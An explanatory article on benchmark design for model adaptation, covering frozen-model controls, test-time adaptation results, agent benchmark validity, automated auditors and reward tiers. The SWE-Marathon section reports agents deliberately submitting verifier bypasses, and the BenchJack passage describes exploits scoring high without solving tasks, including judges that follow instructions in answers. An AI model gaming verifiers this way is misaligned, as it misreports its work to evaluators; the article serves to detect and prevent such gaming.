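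Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal this. They built a benchmark called CCC, in which one type of corruption gradually turns into another. Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. They chose the corruptions to keep the unadapted model's accuracy roughly constant throughout a run, so if a method's accuracy falls, the cause is the method and not harder images. The table gives accuracy in per cent for selected methods, and the average covers five test sets.

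| Method | Usual test (750,000 images) | CCC, medium difficulty (7.5 million) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| New normalization statistics for each batch | 31.5 | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 | 19.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 | 25.8 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

ETA has more than twice the accuracy of the unadapted model on the usual test, but it almost stops working on the longer one. Of the seven published methods that train the model, only EATA stayed above the unadapted model on every test set, and it too fell below (38.5% against 42.0%) when Press and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer. The method in the second row is a useful control because it trains nothing. It only recomputes, for each batch of images, some statistics that the network uses to scale its internal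 values. Its average is higher than that of six of the seven published methods.

RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. ETA reaches its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so it recovers quickly from each reset. RDumb adapts between resets, so it is not a frozen control. Its lead suggests that the weight changes other methods kept for longer than 1,000 steps did more harm than good.

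CCC has no inversion. The best score without adaptation (F) is 20.5, or 28.9 if recomputing the statistics doesn't count as adaptation, and the best score with it (A) is at least 37.9. The benchmark rewards adaptation, but most of the methods adapted badly. In both CCC and online accuracy, a very simple baseline beat the published methods, but with online accuracy the metric itself was at fault.

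Newer methods have overtaken some of these results. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when the data appear to have changed instead of at fixed intervals, and scores two to three points higher than RDumb on CCC at medium difficulty. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reset the model when its predictions concentrate on a few classes, beginning with the layers closest to the output, where the damage starts. They report a 44.12% improvement over the previous best on the hardest level of CCC.

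Resets may not be necessary. The ROID method continually mixes the original weights back into the adapted ones and never resets. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that ROID's accuracy on the three levels of CCC is 52.4%, 45.8% and 13.9%, compared with 37.2%, 25.7% and 1.3% for the unadapted model. Adding RDumb's resets to ROID makes it slightly worse.

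Collapse is still common among other methods. In a teacher-student method, the student trains on the predictions of a teacher whose weights are a slow average of the student's own. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on CCC with batches of 64 images. They scored between 1.1% and 13.1%, below the unadapted model's 16.8%. The student's errors slowly reach the teacher, which passes them back. Freezing the teacher at the original weights raised the range to between 16.3% and 26.3%, but it also holds back useful learning. On another of the paper's long tests, it lowered CoTTA's score from 52.8% to 35.4%. Over five long tests with this batch size, RDumb still had the best average of any method.

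In all of these studies a longer run favoured the unadapted model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*. They pretrained an encoder, a network that turns the description of a grid into lists of numbers, and then trained a second network, the reasoner, to predict from these numbers whether the grid would stay stable after a fault. They trained the reasoner in every version of the experiment, so "frozen" refers only to the encoder.

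| Training steps | Frozen encoder | Fully adapted encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8488 | 0.8459 |
| 6,200 | 0.9060 | 0.9116 |
| 7,200 | 0.9179 | 0.9234 |
| 8,200 | 0.9208 | 0.9285 |
| Each run's own stopping point | 0.9236 | 0.9529 |

In the first row, the frozen encoder beats the adapted one by 0.29 percentage points. This is an average of three runs, taken before either version had finished learning, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that freezing is better. From 6,200 steps on, the adapted encoder leads. At equal training length, its lead stays below one point and appears in only three of the five pairs of runs. At the stopping points, the lead is 2.93 points and appears in all five pairs, but the adapted runs had also trained for longer, averaging 12,040 steps compared with 9,000. A benchmark with a budget of 4,000 steps would therefore have shown the frozen encoder slightly ahead,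 a result that more training reverses.

### Adapting an agent's context or its weights

For language-model agents, the strongest baseline to compare with training is often the same model, without further training, with its earlier attempts included in its prompt. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks from four environments: a software repository, a set of simulated apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent received the tasks from each environment one at a time, in random order, and could use what it had learned on earlier ones.

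The evaluator scored each task before the agent learned from it, as in online accuracy. A blind rule has much less to exploit here because each task appears only once and the order is random, so there are no runs of identical answers to repeat. The agent carries knowledge of the environment from one task to the next, which is what the comparison is meant to measure.

Mirtaheri and colleagues tested two ways of training the weights. The first was GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the Qwen counting task. The second was SDPO, in which the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when given extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task. The context column below uses their best policy, which keeps successful attempts until the space for them is full. The figures are mean success rates in per cent.

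| Weights | No earlier attempts in context | Earlier attempts in context |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.8 | 49.4 |
| Trained with SDPO | 27.1 | 48.2 |
| Trained with GRPO | 37.0 | 51.6 |

The frozen model with context beats the best result from training alone by 12.4 points. Supplying context is adaptation only in the broad sense. If a task is meant to measure training and its rules fix the context, the best trained model beats the frozen one by 8.2 points. If candidates may also supply earlier attempts as context, that margin shrinks to 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 on the two scores. Nearly all of a high score would then come from something other than training.

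SDPO's effect varied widely between environments. It raised success in the repository from 13.4% to 16.8% and in the laboratory from 15.6% to 19.2%, but lowered it in the apps from 57.7% to 44.8%. Weight training can therefore help in some environments and still average below the frozen model. Keeping earlier attempts in context also had a drawback in the database tasks, where agents increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to check it. GRPO partly restored this checking. These results come from one model, fairly short streams and particular training settings, and Mirtaheri and colleagues expect that longer streams or other models could change how the methods compare.

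### When the unadapted model is the better solution

Somebody who needs a working system may not care whether the model adapted, and if the frozen model scores higher, using it is often the right decision. Computing class averages takes little compute and does not damage what the model learned earlier. An agent can use its last attempt immediately, without a training run. Huang and colleagues also kept their encoder frozen so that one set of weights could serve four different tasks, on grids of up to 70,000 connection points (buses), though the largest grid in pretraining had 270. That may justify giving up a point or so of accuracy on one task.

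That objection is about which system to use, but people also use these scores to judge learning methods. The finding that class averages over frozen features beat most published methods on CIFAR-100 is a sound result about a task. An engineer can learn from it what to try first, and a benchmark designer can see that the task leaves little for a learning method to add. But because the baseline does so well without adapting the model, a score of, say, 80% doesn't support the claim that a method is good at continual learning.

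Adaptation may still help on a task where an unadapted model has beaten adaptive methods. In 2023, most test-time adaptation methods scored below an unadapted model on CCC, but ROID now beats that model by a wide margin on all three difficulty levels.

The frozen or fixed solution also has to win for a reason that will still apply when it is used. The blind classifier guesses the label of the next upload well as long as people keep uploading photographs in groups, but it is useless to somebody who wants to know which landmark is in a single photograph.

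Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, for example about a dangerous subject. Guardrail baselines, which date from 2024, leave the weights unchanged and use a prompt or filter to keep the model from revealing that knowledge. This may be all the developer needs if people can use the model only through a service that applies the guardrails. If the developer publishes the weights, though, anyone can run the model without the guardrails, and it still has the knowledge. A test that scores only the guarded system's answers could give the same score to a model that has lost the knowledge and one that retains it, so a top score is evidence about what the whole system reveals, not about whether the model has unlearned anything.

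## Before release: run submissions that adapt nothing

Most of the unadapted baselines described so far became known after researchers had published scores on the benchmark. A task designer can run the same baselines before release, when fixing the benchmark won't invalidate anyone's results. The procedure uses seven submissions, six that involve no adaptation as the task defines it and one that is the reference solution.

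### Seven submissions, in order

The controls that need the fewest resources come first. Each should go through the real verifier, under the same conditions as a candidate's submission. But if the verifier accepts only weights, the designer has to pass a constant answer directly to the scoring function. The result still matters because a model can learn to give the same answer to every question.

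1. An empty submission, such as a folder with no files or a set of blank answers. It should get the worst possible score. If it gets more, either the verifier gives credit by default, for instance because a crash does not count as a failure, or doing nothing is the right answer to some questions. In the first case, repair the scoring code. In the second, change those questions so that a correct answer requires some action, such as explaining why a request cannot be met.

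2. A constant answer, usually the most common one in the training data. A high score means that the metric mostly reflects how often each answer occurs. Balance the test set, or average the accuracy over the K possible answers, (1/K) Σ a_k, where a_k is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is k. Any constant then scores 1/K. On a test where 70% of the answers are "no", a program that always prints "no" drops from 0.70 to 0.50. Loose string matching can also give credit to a constant, and the repair is a stricter scorer.

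3. A predictor that ignores the input but may use everything else, such as the wording of the question or the order of the examples. The blind classifier that scored 50% on landmark photographs is one. If such a predictor does much better than the constant, something other than the input gives the answer away. Break the link, for example by shuffling the examples or by asking the same question about two images with different answers.

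4. The frozen model as supplied. Save and reload its weights the way a candidate would, so that the control also tests the export step. A high score means that the model can already do the work, and the task needs harder questions or a weaker model. Run this control several times, because the spread shows how large a gain must be before it means anything.

5. The frozen model with the best prompt and output formatting. Choose the prompt on the training data, with as much effort as a candidate could spend on it. If the score rises far above that of the model as supplied, the model already had the ability and the verifier's wording or answer format was hiding it. This happened with the base models in PostTrainBench. Put the better prompt into the verifier, so that candidates get no credit for teaching the model a format.

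6. The frozen model with a small trained output layer, if the task counts that as no adaptation. The layer learns from the task's data, so the rules have to say how they treat it. A high score means that the network's features already separate the answers and leave little for further training to add, as with class averages on CIFAR-100. Look for data on which the supplied features miss the relevant detail.

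7. The reference solution. Run it from the beginning within the candidate's time limit instead of loading weights from an earlier run. Here a high score is the desired result, and the warning sign is a low one. The task may be impossible in the time allowed, or the verifier may reject correct work. If the reference runs properly but does not clearly beat the other six, try a better training recipe or a larger budget before concluding that training cannot help.

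If the verifier cannot determine where a set of weights came from, the best public model that fits the interface belongs on the list too.

Write c₁ to c₆ for the scores of the first six controls and r for the score of the reference. Then

F ≥ max(c₁, …, c₆)  and  A ≥ r,

where F is the best score without adaptation and A the best score with it. The margin r − max(c₁, …, c₆) is therefore only an estimate of A − F, since later submissions can raise either score. After any repair, the designer should rerun all seven submissions, because a change to the test data or the prompt can change every score.

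### An agent that does nothing and passes

The tau-bench benchmark tests how well an agent handles customer requests using software tools. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned only empty responses on tau-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

This happens because some of the requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognize that it can't be done and refuse. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the ticket unchanged, so the benchmark counts it as a success even though the agent neither looked up the booking nor applied a rule.

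Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means a positive evaluation result indicates success at the task. They treat the tau-bench result as a failure of task validity rather than outcome validity, since the ticket ends in the right state. SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, fails on outcome validity because an incorrect repair can still pass its tests.

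If a frozen model can get a top score, the benchmark also lacks task validity, which requires that a candidate can succeed if and only if it has the capability being tested. The designer then has to change the questions, the model or the rules rather than the scoring code. The reference solution tests whether a candidate with the capability can succeed.

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On one, SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks. The checklist recommends providing an automatic reference solver and closely examining outliers in pilot runs. For example, if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

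The checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) advises benchmark authors to run the empty submission on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw in the evaluation logic. Results for each task are more useful here than an average, because a designer can repair the tasks that the idle agent passed and keep the rest. The 38% does not show that the GPT-4o agent was worse than an idle one, since the GPT-4o agent may have passed harder tasks that the idle agent failed.

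### Controls on all 300 tasks

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) builds these controls into its task generation. Its 300 tasks use the software that companies use to manage orders, stock and manufacturing. For example, an agent might have to fill several customers' orders on time at the lowest cost. Each task's instruction, starting environment, reference solution and verifier all come from one formal specification, which makes them less likely to contradict one another.

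Rana and Ivanov then ran two controls on every task. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300, and the reference solution got full reward on all 300. The benchmark gives partial credit for meeting some of a task's constraints, so the agent that did nothing could have earned credit for breaking no rule about suppliers. The two results show that the verifier agrees with the specification. Both would also hold if the specification misstated the business rule, so they still want independent checks of it.

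A third check is for scores that are too good. The reference solution comes from a solver that proves no cheaper plan satisfies the constraints. If an agent's plan appears to satisfy them all at a lower cost, either the specification or the verifier is wrong, so Rana and Ivanov flag every such run. In a fourth check, a language model compares the instruction, environment, reference and verifier and reports contradictions. When any check finds a defect, Rana and Ivanov correct the specification or the program that translates it, and regenerate all the affected tasks.

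Model-adaptation tasks rarely have a provable optimum. The reference is only the best recipe the benchmark's designers found, so a submission that beats it may simply be better. Designers can sometimes set a limit another way. For example, if a manual check finds that about 3% of the test labels are wrong, a legitimately adapted model should score around 97% at most, and a perfect score suggests that the model has learned the answer key.

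### Searching for shortcuts nobody listed

The seven submissions test only for faults the designer thought of. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) also search for others. Their benchmark has 20 long software tasks with limits of two to ten hours. Before accepting a task, they require that the reference solution passes and that an agent doing nothing fails. They usually run three pilot attempts with strong agents and read the logs to see whether the agent or the task caused each failure. In parallel, an adversarial agent looks for ways to pass without doing the work. When it finds one, they patch the task and validate it again. They repeat the search as agents improve, and the project's history records 12 shortcuts found and patched before release.

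Desai and colleagues then audited 1,300 runs by 13 combinations of model and agent software. A language-model judge read each run and gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut. In 132 runs (10.2%), the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass of the verifier, but none of these runs earned a reward.

The defences stopped the kinds of bypass that the judge could detect. Even if the 132 attempts were independent, finding no successful bypasses would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% (3/132, at 95% confidence). A shortcut that passed the verifier and left no trace for the judge would count as an honest pass, so Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

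Ordinary pilot runs are not enough to find bypasses. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. At those rates, the chance of seeing at least one bypass in three pilot runs is about 59% (1 − 0.74³) for GPT-5.5, but only 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. A designer who pilots a task with a model that rarely submits bypasses learns little about the task's shortcuts, so it makes sense to instruct an agent to look for them.

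One SWE-Marathon task gives an agent ten hours to train Llama-3.2-1B until its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rises from about 0.26 to at least 0.45. The starting score is well below the threshold, so an untouched model should fail. However, Desai and colleagues describe no separate frozen control and give no score for the frozen model with a better prompt. The run with an idle agent cannot replace either, because an agent has to write the address of its trained checkpoint into a file. An idle agent writes no address, so it fails however good the frozen model is. For a frozen control, the designers would have to submit the untrained model at a valid address.

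### What automated auditors find and miss

Reviewing every task by hand is slow, and several groups now have language models do part of it. BenchJack, the tool that Wang, Li and colleagues built, goes furthest because it tries to prove that a flaw matters. It maps how a benchmark computes its scores, scans for eight classes of flaw and then builds a submission that scores as high as possible without solving anything. The classes are

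- poor isolation between agent and evaluator,
- answers shipped with the test,
- execution of the agent's code by the evaluator,
- language-model judges that follow instructions in an answer,
- weak string matching,
- gaps in the evaluation logic,
- trust in output that the agent can alter, and
- excessive permissions.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. The working exploits confirm the flaws they rely on, but other reported flaws may be harmless or mistaken. These results also don't show how many flaws BenchJack missed.

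Its repair experiments matter more to a designer. After a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original exploit almost always stopped working. But when Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack again on the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. A designer who retested only the original exploit would therefore have declared several vulnerable benchmarks repaired. On the four sounder benchmarks, three rounds of patching and renewed search brought the share below 10%, and two of them reached zero. Patches worked poorly where the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, because fixing that requires a redesign.

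Other auditors look for contradictions and omissions in a task's files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, scoring script and environment and prompts it to find defects. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that can also read the records of earlier runs. Both groups compared their findings with defects that people had independently identified in BIXBench (bioinformatics) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work). Recall is the share of these known defects that the auditor found, counting only exact matches.

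| Auditor | Known defects | Recall | Share of findings that match a known defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, best single model | 24 in BIXBench | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| BenchGuard, five models pooled | 24 in BIXBench | 83.3% | not reported |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 24 in BIXBench | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2 | 66.7% | 58.3% |

The last column can understate the share of findings that are correct, because an auditor may find a real defect that the human reviewers missed. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 11 additional findings on Terminal-Bench 2 by hand, eight were exactly correct. The extra findings in BIXBench were weaker. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 that matched no known defect and judged 24 to be strong candidates, covering five separate problems. Sorting them took less than an hour, and the audit of 50 tasks by five models cost under $15,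 so even a tool with many false findings can be worth running.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues flagged major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. If the auditor's error rates there are at least as high as on Terminal-Bench 2, a sizeable share of those flags is wrong and it has missed other defects.

None of the recall figures is for shortcuts alone. Many of the known defects are vague instructions or wrong reference answers, which often make a task harder than intended. An auditor also has to run the frozen model to learn its score. Reading the files isn't enough, because the verifier, instructions and reference can be entirely consistent in a task that the model already solves.

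### An invented example

The following task and all its numbers are invented. An agent has six hours to train a small model that answers questions about photographs of supermarket shelves. It submits only weights, which are scored by accuracy on 2,000 held-out questions with four options each. The task is meant to test whether the agent can improve how the model reads images, so under the rules, adding a new output layer to the frozen model does not count as adaptation.

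| Control | First score | What it revealed | Repair | Score after all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty submission | 0.04 | The answer key was blank for 80 questions about products not in the picture | Add an explicit option, "not shown" | 0.00 |
| Always option A | 0.41 | The correct answer was too often listed first | Shuffle the options | 0.26 |
| Question without the photograph | 0.58 | The wording often gave the answer away | Ask each question about two photographs with different answers | 0.29 |
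| Frozen model as supplied | 0.37 | Looked reassuringly low | None until the next control | 0.46 |
| Frozen model, best prompt and format | 0.70 | The verifier rejected correct answers given as full sentences | Use the better prompt and accept sentences | 0.47 |
| Frozen model, trained output layer | 0.74 | The layer had learned the same clues from the wording | Same as for the question without the photograph | 0.55 |
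| Reference solution | 0.76 | Almost no advantage over the output layer | Rerun on the repaired task | 0.72 |

If the designer had run only the frozen model and the reference, the first version would have looked excellent, with a gain of 0.39. But the reference beat the best control by 0.02, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.014 if the two scores are independent. The designer therefore decides to repair the task.

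After the repairs, the reference scores lower, but its margin over the best control has grown to 0.17, more than ten standard errors. The designer can release this version once an adversarial agent has searched it and the controls have passed again after any resulting patch. If the output layer had still scored within a point or two of the reference, the designer should have tried a longer time limit and a better training recipe, then dropped the task if neither widened the margin.

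## Setting reward tiers so that an unadapted model cannot reach the top

The controls measure how well a submission can score without adaptation, but the designer still has to decide how much reward each score earns. If the threshold for the top reward is below the best unadapted score, a submission can earn that reward with the frozen model, however accurately the verifier measures the metric.

With reward tiers, the reward is a step function of the metric. For thresholds T₁ < T₂ < … < T_K and rewards R₁ < R₂ < … < R_K, a submission with score s earns

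R(s) = R_k, where k is the highest tier with s ≥ T_k,

and 0 if it passes no threshold.

### A frozen model in the top tier

In this invented example, an agent has to train a model to answer questions and submit it with a short script that may tidy the output. Accuracy of 40% earns a reward of 0.3, 55% earns 0.6 and 70% earns 1.0. The designer tested only the model as supplied, which scored 35%, and concluded that an untrained model would earn nothing. But many of the model's errors were correct answers in the wrong format. One agent only writes a formatting rule, a second only trains the model, and a third does both.

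| Submission | Accuracy | Tier reward | Gain over the model as supplied (35%) | Gain over the strongest frozen control (72%) | Share of the possible gain over that control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with formatting rule | 72% | 1.0 | +37 points | 0 | 0 |
| Trained model | 66% | 0.6 | +31 points | −6 points | −0.21 |
| Trained model with formatting rule | 81% | 1.0 | +46 points | +9 points | 0.32 |

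The thresholds are set in absolute accuracy, so the reward doesn't measure how much a model learned during the task. The frozen model can reach the top threshold of 70%, and because the reward stops rising there, it ties with the best trained model, which scores nine points higher. Raising the top threshold to 75% would keep the frozen model out of the top tier, but it would still earn 0.6, as much as the model trained to 66%.

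Scoring by gain subtracts the same number from every score, so it doesn't change the order of the submissions. The frozen model still ranks above the model trained to 66%, but it now earns nothing, so an agent has no reason to submit it. This works only if the baseline is the frozen model with the formatting rule applied. If the baseline is the supplied model's 35%, the formatting rule alone looks like a gain of 37 points.

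The −6 is not a fair measure of the second agent's training either, because its model ran without the formatting rule. If the verifier applied the rule to every submission, the comparison would show what the training added.

Absolute thresholds can also reward training that made the model worse. In the exploratory run by Meng and colleagues, the trained model improved from 8% to 21% over several attempts. With thresholds at 10% and 20%, it would have cleared two tiers, although the untouched model scored 33%.

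### What published tiers have hidden

No published task with reward tiers seems to have given its top reward to a frozen model or a trivial submission. This is only weak reassurance, since nobody would notice such a case unless somebody submitted the frozen model and reported its reward. Published results do show large differences between submissions in the same tier.

MLE-bench is a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent receives the medal that its score would have won against the human teams. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), the gold threshold is the score at a rank that depends on the number of teams, N:

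- the top 10% of teams if N is below 100,
- the top 10 teams if N is between 100 and 249, and
- the top 10 + 0.002N teams if N is 250 or more.

Agents can bring their own methods to these competitions, so a medal is not meant to show that they adapted a given model, but the medal thresholds still illustrate the arithmetic of setting tiers. *MLZero* (2025) lists thresholds for several competitions. In Random Acts of Pizza, silver starts at 0.7648 and gold at 0.9791, so scores of 0.77 and 0.97 both win silver. In Aerial Cactus Identification, bronze, silver and gold all start at 1.0000, while the median team scored 0.9991. According to *MLE-World* (2026), 150 teams share a perfect score there, and a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal.

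Medal totals can also depend heavily on a few tasks. Of the 17 tasks in *MLE-World*, 12 never produced a gold medal, and one task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all golds. Ranking agents by their share of golds sometimes reversed their ranking by average percentile. The size of an agent's lead can also depend on whether all medals or only golds are counted. In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report 60 medals for their agent, 49 of them gold, and 55 for a Claude Code baseline, 34 of them gold.

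For each of its competitions, *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* gives the score of a do-nothing submission next to the gold threshold and the perfect score, so readers can check whether a trivial submission would reach the top tier. A do-nothing submission might, for example, return each tweet unchanged, predict how often each class occurs, or fill an image with its mean pixel value. For a model-adaptation task, the table should also include the score of the strongest control that leaves the model frozen.

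### Ten leading models with the same grade

The clearest published example of a cap comes from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 numerically scored programming contests. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored the benchmark's already released runs. The ten best models fall into three statistically distinct groups by average contest performance. Dong and colleagues then graded the same runs pass or fail against the median human contestant. Five models passed on 39 of the 40 problems, and the differences among all ten could no longer be distinguished from noise. Yet 47.8% of all runs had beaten the median human, so pass/fail grading discarded differences that the contests had measured.

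Giving partial credit for scores below the median human score did not help, because the leading models already scored above it. Crediting only the margin above the median human score brought back all three groups.

Dong and colleagues also tested raising the bar as a fix. They divided the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later. With the bar at the contest winner's score, the ten best later models separated into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A bar chosen to separate the earlier models left the later ones tied. With six bars per problem, the later models again fell into three groups, so tiers can work if there are enough of them and they cover a wide enough range.

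A designer who raises the top threshold to exclude a frozen model may set it beyond what training can achieve in the time allowed. Nobody would then earn the top reward, and the frozen model may still reach the lower tiers.

### Luck near a threshold

Suppose the invented task has 200 test questions, drawn afresh for each try, and a model has a true accuracy of 68%. It needs 140 correct answers for the top tier. On average it gets 136, with a standard deviation of

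√(200 × 0.68 × 0.32) ≈ 6.6,

so it reaches 140 about three times in ten. If an agent has five independent tries and keeps the best result, its chance of the full reward is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83.

A frozen model with a true accuracy of 68% has the same chance. A control below the threshold therefore doesn't make the task safe unless the gap is large compared with the noise. With 2,000 questions, the chance falls to about 3% for one try and 14% for five independent tries. If the five tries use the same questions, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is usually lower.

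With a continuous reward, luck still affects the score but changes the reward less. In the example, crossing 70% raises the reward from 0.6 to 1.0, whereas one more correct answer would raise a linear reward only slightly.

### How five benchmarks set their scales

RSI-Bench places four anchors on the reward scale of each task: a weak baseline at 0, a reference solution at 0.3, a state-of-the-art solution at 0.6 and an upper bound at 1.0. Before release, a reviewer reruns the anchors and reads a complete agent run to see whether the score changed for a real reason.

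RSI-Bench's overview gives no rule for scores between two anchors. A submission halfway between the reference and the state-of-the-art solution would earn 0.45 if the reward rises linearly between them, but only 0.3 if the anchors are thresholds. The terminal task described earlier has a continuous reward, but the other tasks may not.

The zero point matters as much as the top. In the Qwen counting task it is the frozen model's score, but in other tasks the baseline may be a deliberately weak method. RSI-Bench's *Tasks* includes one where agents train a small model with the help of a larger teacher. *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which describes what appears to be the same task, says agents start from "a weak answer-only baseline". If that baseline scores below the untouched student model, returning the student untouched would earn a positive reward. This could realistically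 happen, since four of the Llama runs described earlier ended below their untrained control.

In Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, agents rewrite the training algorithm in each of ten research repositories, and the benchmark scores the model that the new code produces. The ten metrics have different units, so Chi and colleagues convert each one to a common scale:

σ(x) = 0.1 · (φ(x) − φ₀) / (φ_b − φ₀) if φ(x) ≤ φ_b,

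σ(x) = 0.1 + 0.9 · (φ(x) − φ_b) / (φ\* − φ_b) if φ(x) > φ_b.

Here φ turns the metric x into a quantity that rises with quality. Its value is φ₀ for a model with no knowledge of the task, φ_b for the result of the repository's own algorithm, and φ\* for the optimum. In the RAGEN task, the repository's algorithm solves 17.0% of the held-out problems. A submission that solves 54.9% earns 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.549 − 0.170)/(1 − 0.170), or 0.51.

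The choice of φ can change a result considerably. One task measures perplexity, which is lower for better language models and equals 1 for a perfect one. A submission lowered it from 53.4 to 16.2, which is 71% of the way to 1 on a linear scale. Perplexity is the exponential of the underlying prediction error, and on the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues use, the same improvement is only 30% of the distance.

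An agent that returns the repository unchanged earns 0.1, apart from random variation between training runs. That is not negligible, since the mean over 290 attempts was 0.166, and four of the 29 agent configurations averaged less than 0.1. Chi and colleagues included the lower branch because they want the scores to be usable as rewards for training agents. 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, and if all of these earned zero, near misses and complete failures would get the same reward.

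However, the scale assigns 0.1 to the repository's original algorithm and has no fixed score for the frozen starting model. If the original algorithm made a model worse, code that trained nothing would earn more than 0.1. At the other end of the scale, five RAGEN runs tie at 1.000. These runs did train the model, using imitation of optimal moves instead of reinforcement learning, but the metric cannot rank them against each other because they all have a perfect solve rate.

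Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, use a simpler formula for their 26 engineering tasks. For a task reward r, a baseline b and a ceiling c, the normalized score is

max(0, min(1, (r − b)/(c − b))).

One task is to teach the language model Qwen3-8B chess tactics. While building each task, Cole and colleagues check that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline score, which the formula converts to 0. There is no pass mark. They also reject a task in its current form if a leading agent's average over three attempts gets two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling, which makes ties at the top less likely.

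The ceilings are of different kinds. Six are exact answers, such as every chess puzzle solved, and six are estimated engineering limits. Four add a margin to the best known result, eight come from a model or reference solution, and the other two are targets set by the task authors. Cole and colleagues warn that some ceilings may be unreachable and that agents may exceed others. Submissions that exceed a ceiling all receive the same score, because scores are capped at 1. *RSI-Forge* normalizes its scores with a target that may be unreachable, which avoids such ties but makes a low score harder to interpret.

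An older scheme applied tiers to single examples. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe the scoring of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Teams received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs, and had to remove the influence of certain people's images. The ideal result was a model that behaved as if its developers had retrained it without those images. For each image s to be forgotten, a number ε_s expressed how easily an attacker could tell the unlearned models' outputs from the retrained models' outputs. Smaller was better. The points for an image were

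H(ε_s) = 2 / 2ⁿ,

where n is the number of the bin that ε_s falls into. The bins are 0.5 wide and their numbers start at 1, so an image earns 1 point in the best bin, ½ in the next and ¼ after that. The forgetting score F is the average over all images to be forgotten, and

final score = F × (accuracy on the remaining training data, relative to the retrained model) × (test accuracy, relative to the retrained model).

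Triantafillou and colleagues chose bins because raw values of ε are noisy and a simple average would hide differences between images. An ε just above a boundary still halves the points for one image, but averaging over many images smooths out the steps. A single set of tiers applied to the final score would lack this smoothing.

An untouched model should keep nearly all its accuracy, so only F would lower its score. Whether F does so depends on how much the images to be forgotten influenced the model. If an image had almost no influence, the untouched model already treats it as a retrained model would, and earns points without forgetting anything. *When unlearning is free* (2025) reused the metric on two other image collections and found no discernible difference in forgetting quality when it left out low-influence examples. Anyone reusing the metric should therefore compute the untouched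 model's score and report it alongside the others.

The schemes differ most in what they pay for leaving everything as it was.

| Scheme | Lowest reward | Highest reward | Reward for no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI-Bench | Weak baseline (0) | Upper bound (1.0) | 0 if the baseline is the frozen model |
| AI4AI-Bench | Uninformative or missing model (0) | Task optimum (1.0) | About 0.1 for the original code |
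| OWE-Bench | Baseline or worse (0) | Estimated ceiling (1) | 0 |
| MLE-bench | No medal | Gold medal | Depends on whether a trivial submission passes a threshold |
| 2023 unlearning competition | Outputs easy to distinguish from a retrained model's | Outputs hard to distinguish, accuracy preserved | The untouched model's own forgetting score, nearly undiminished |

### Choosing a rule and paying for it

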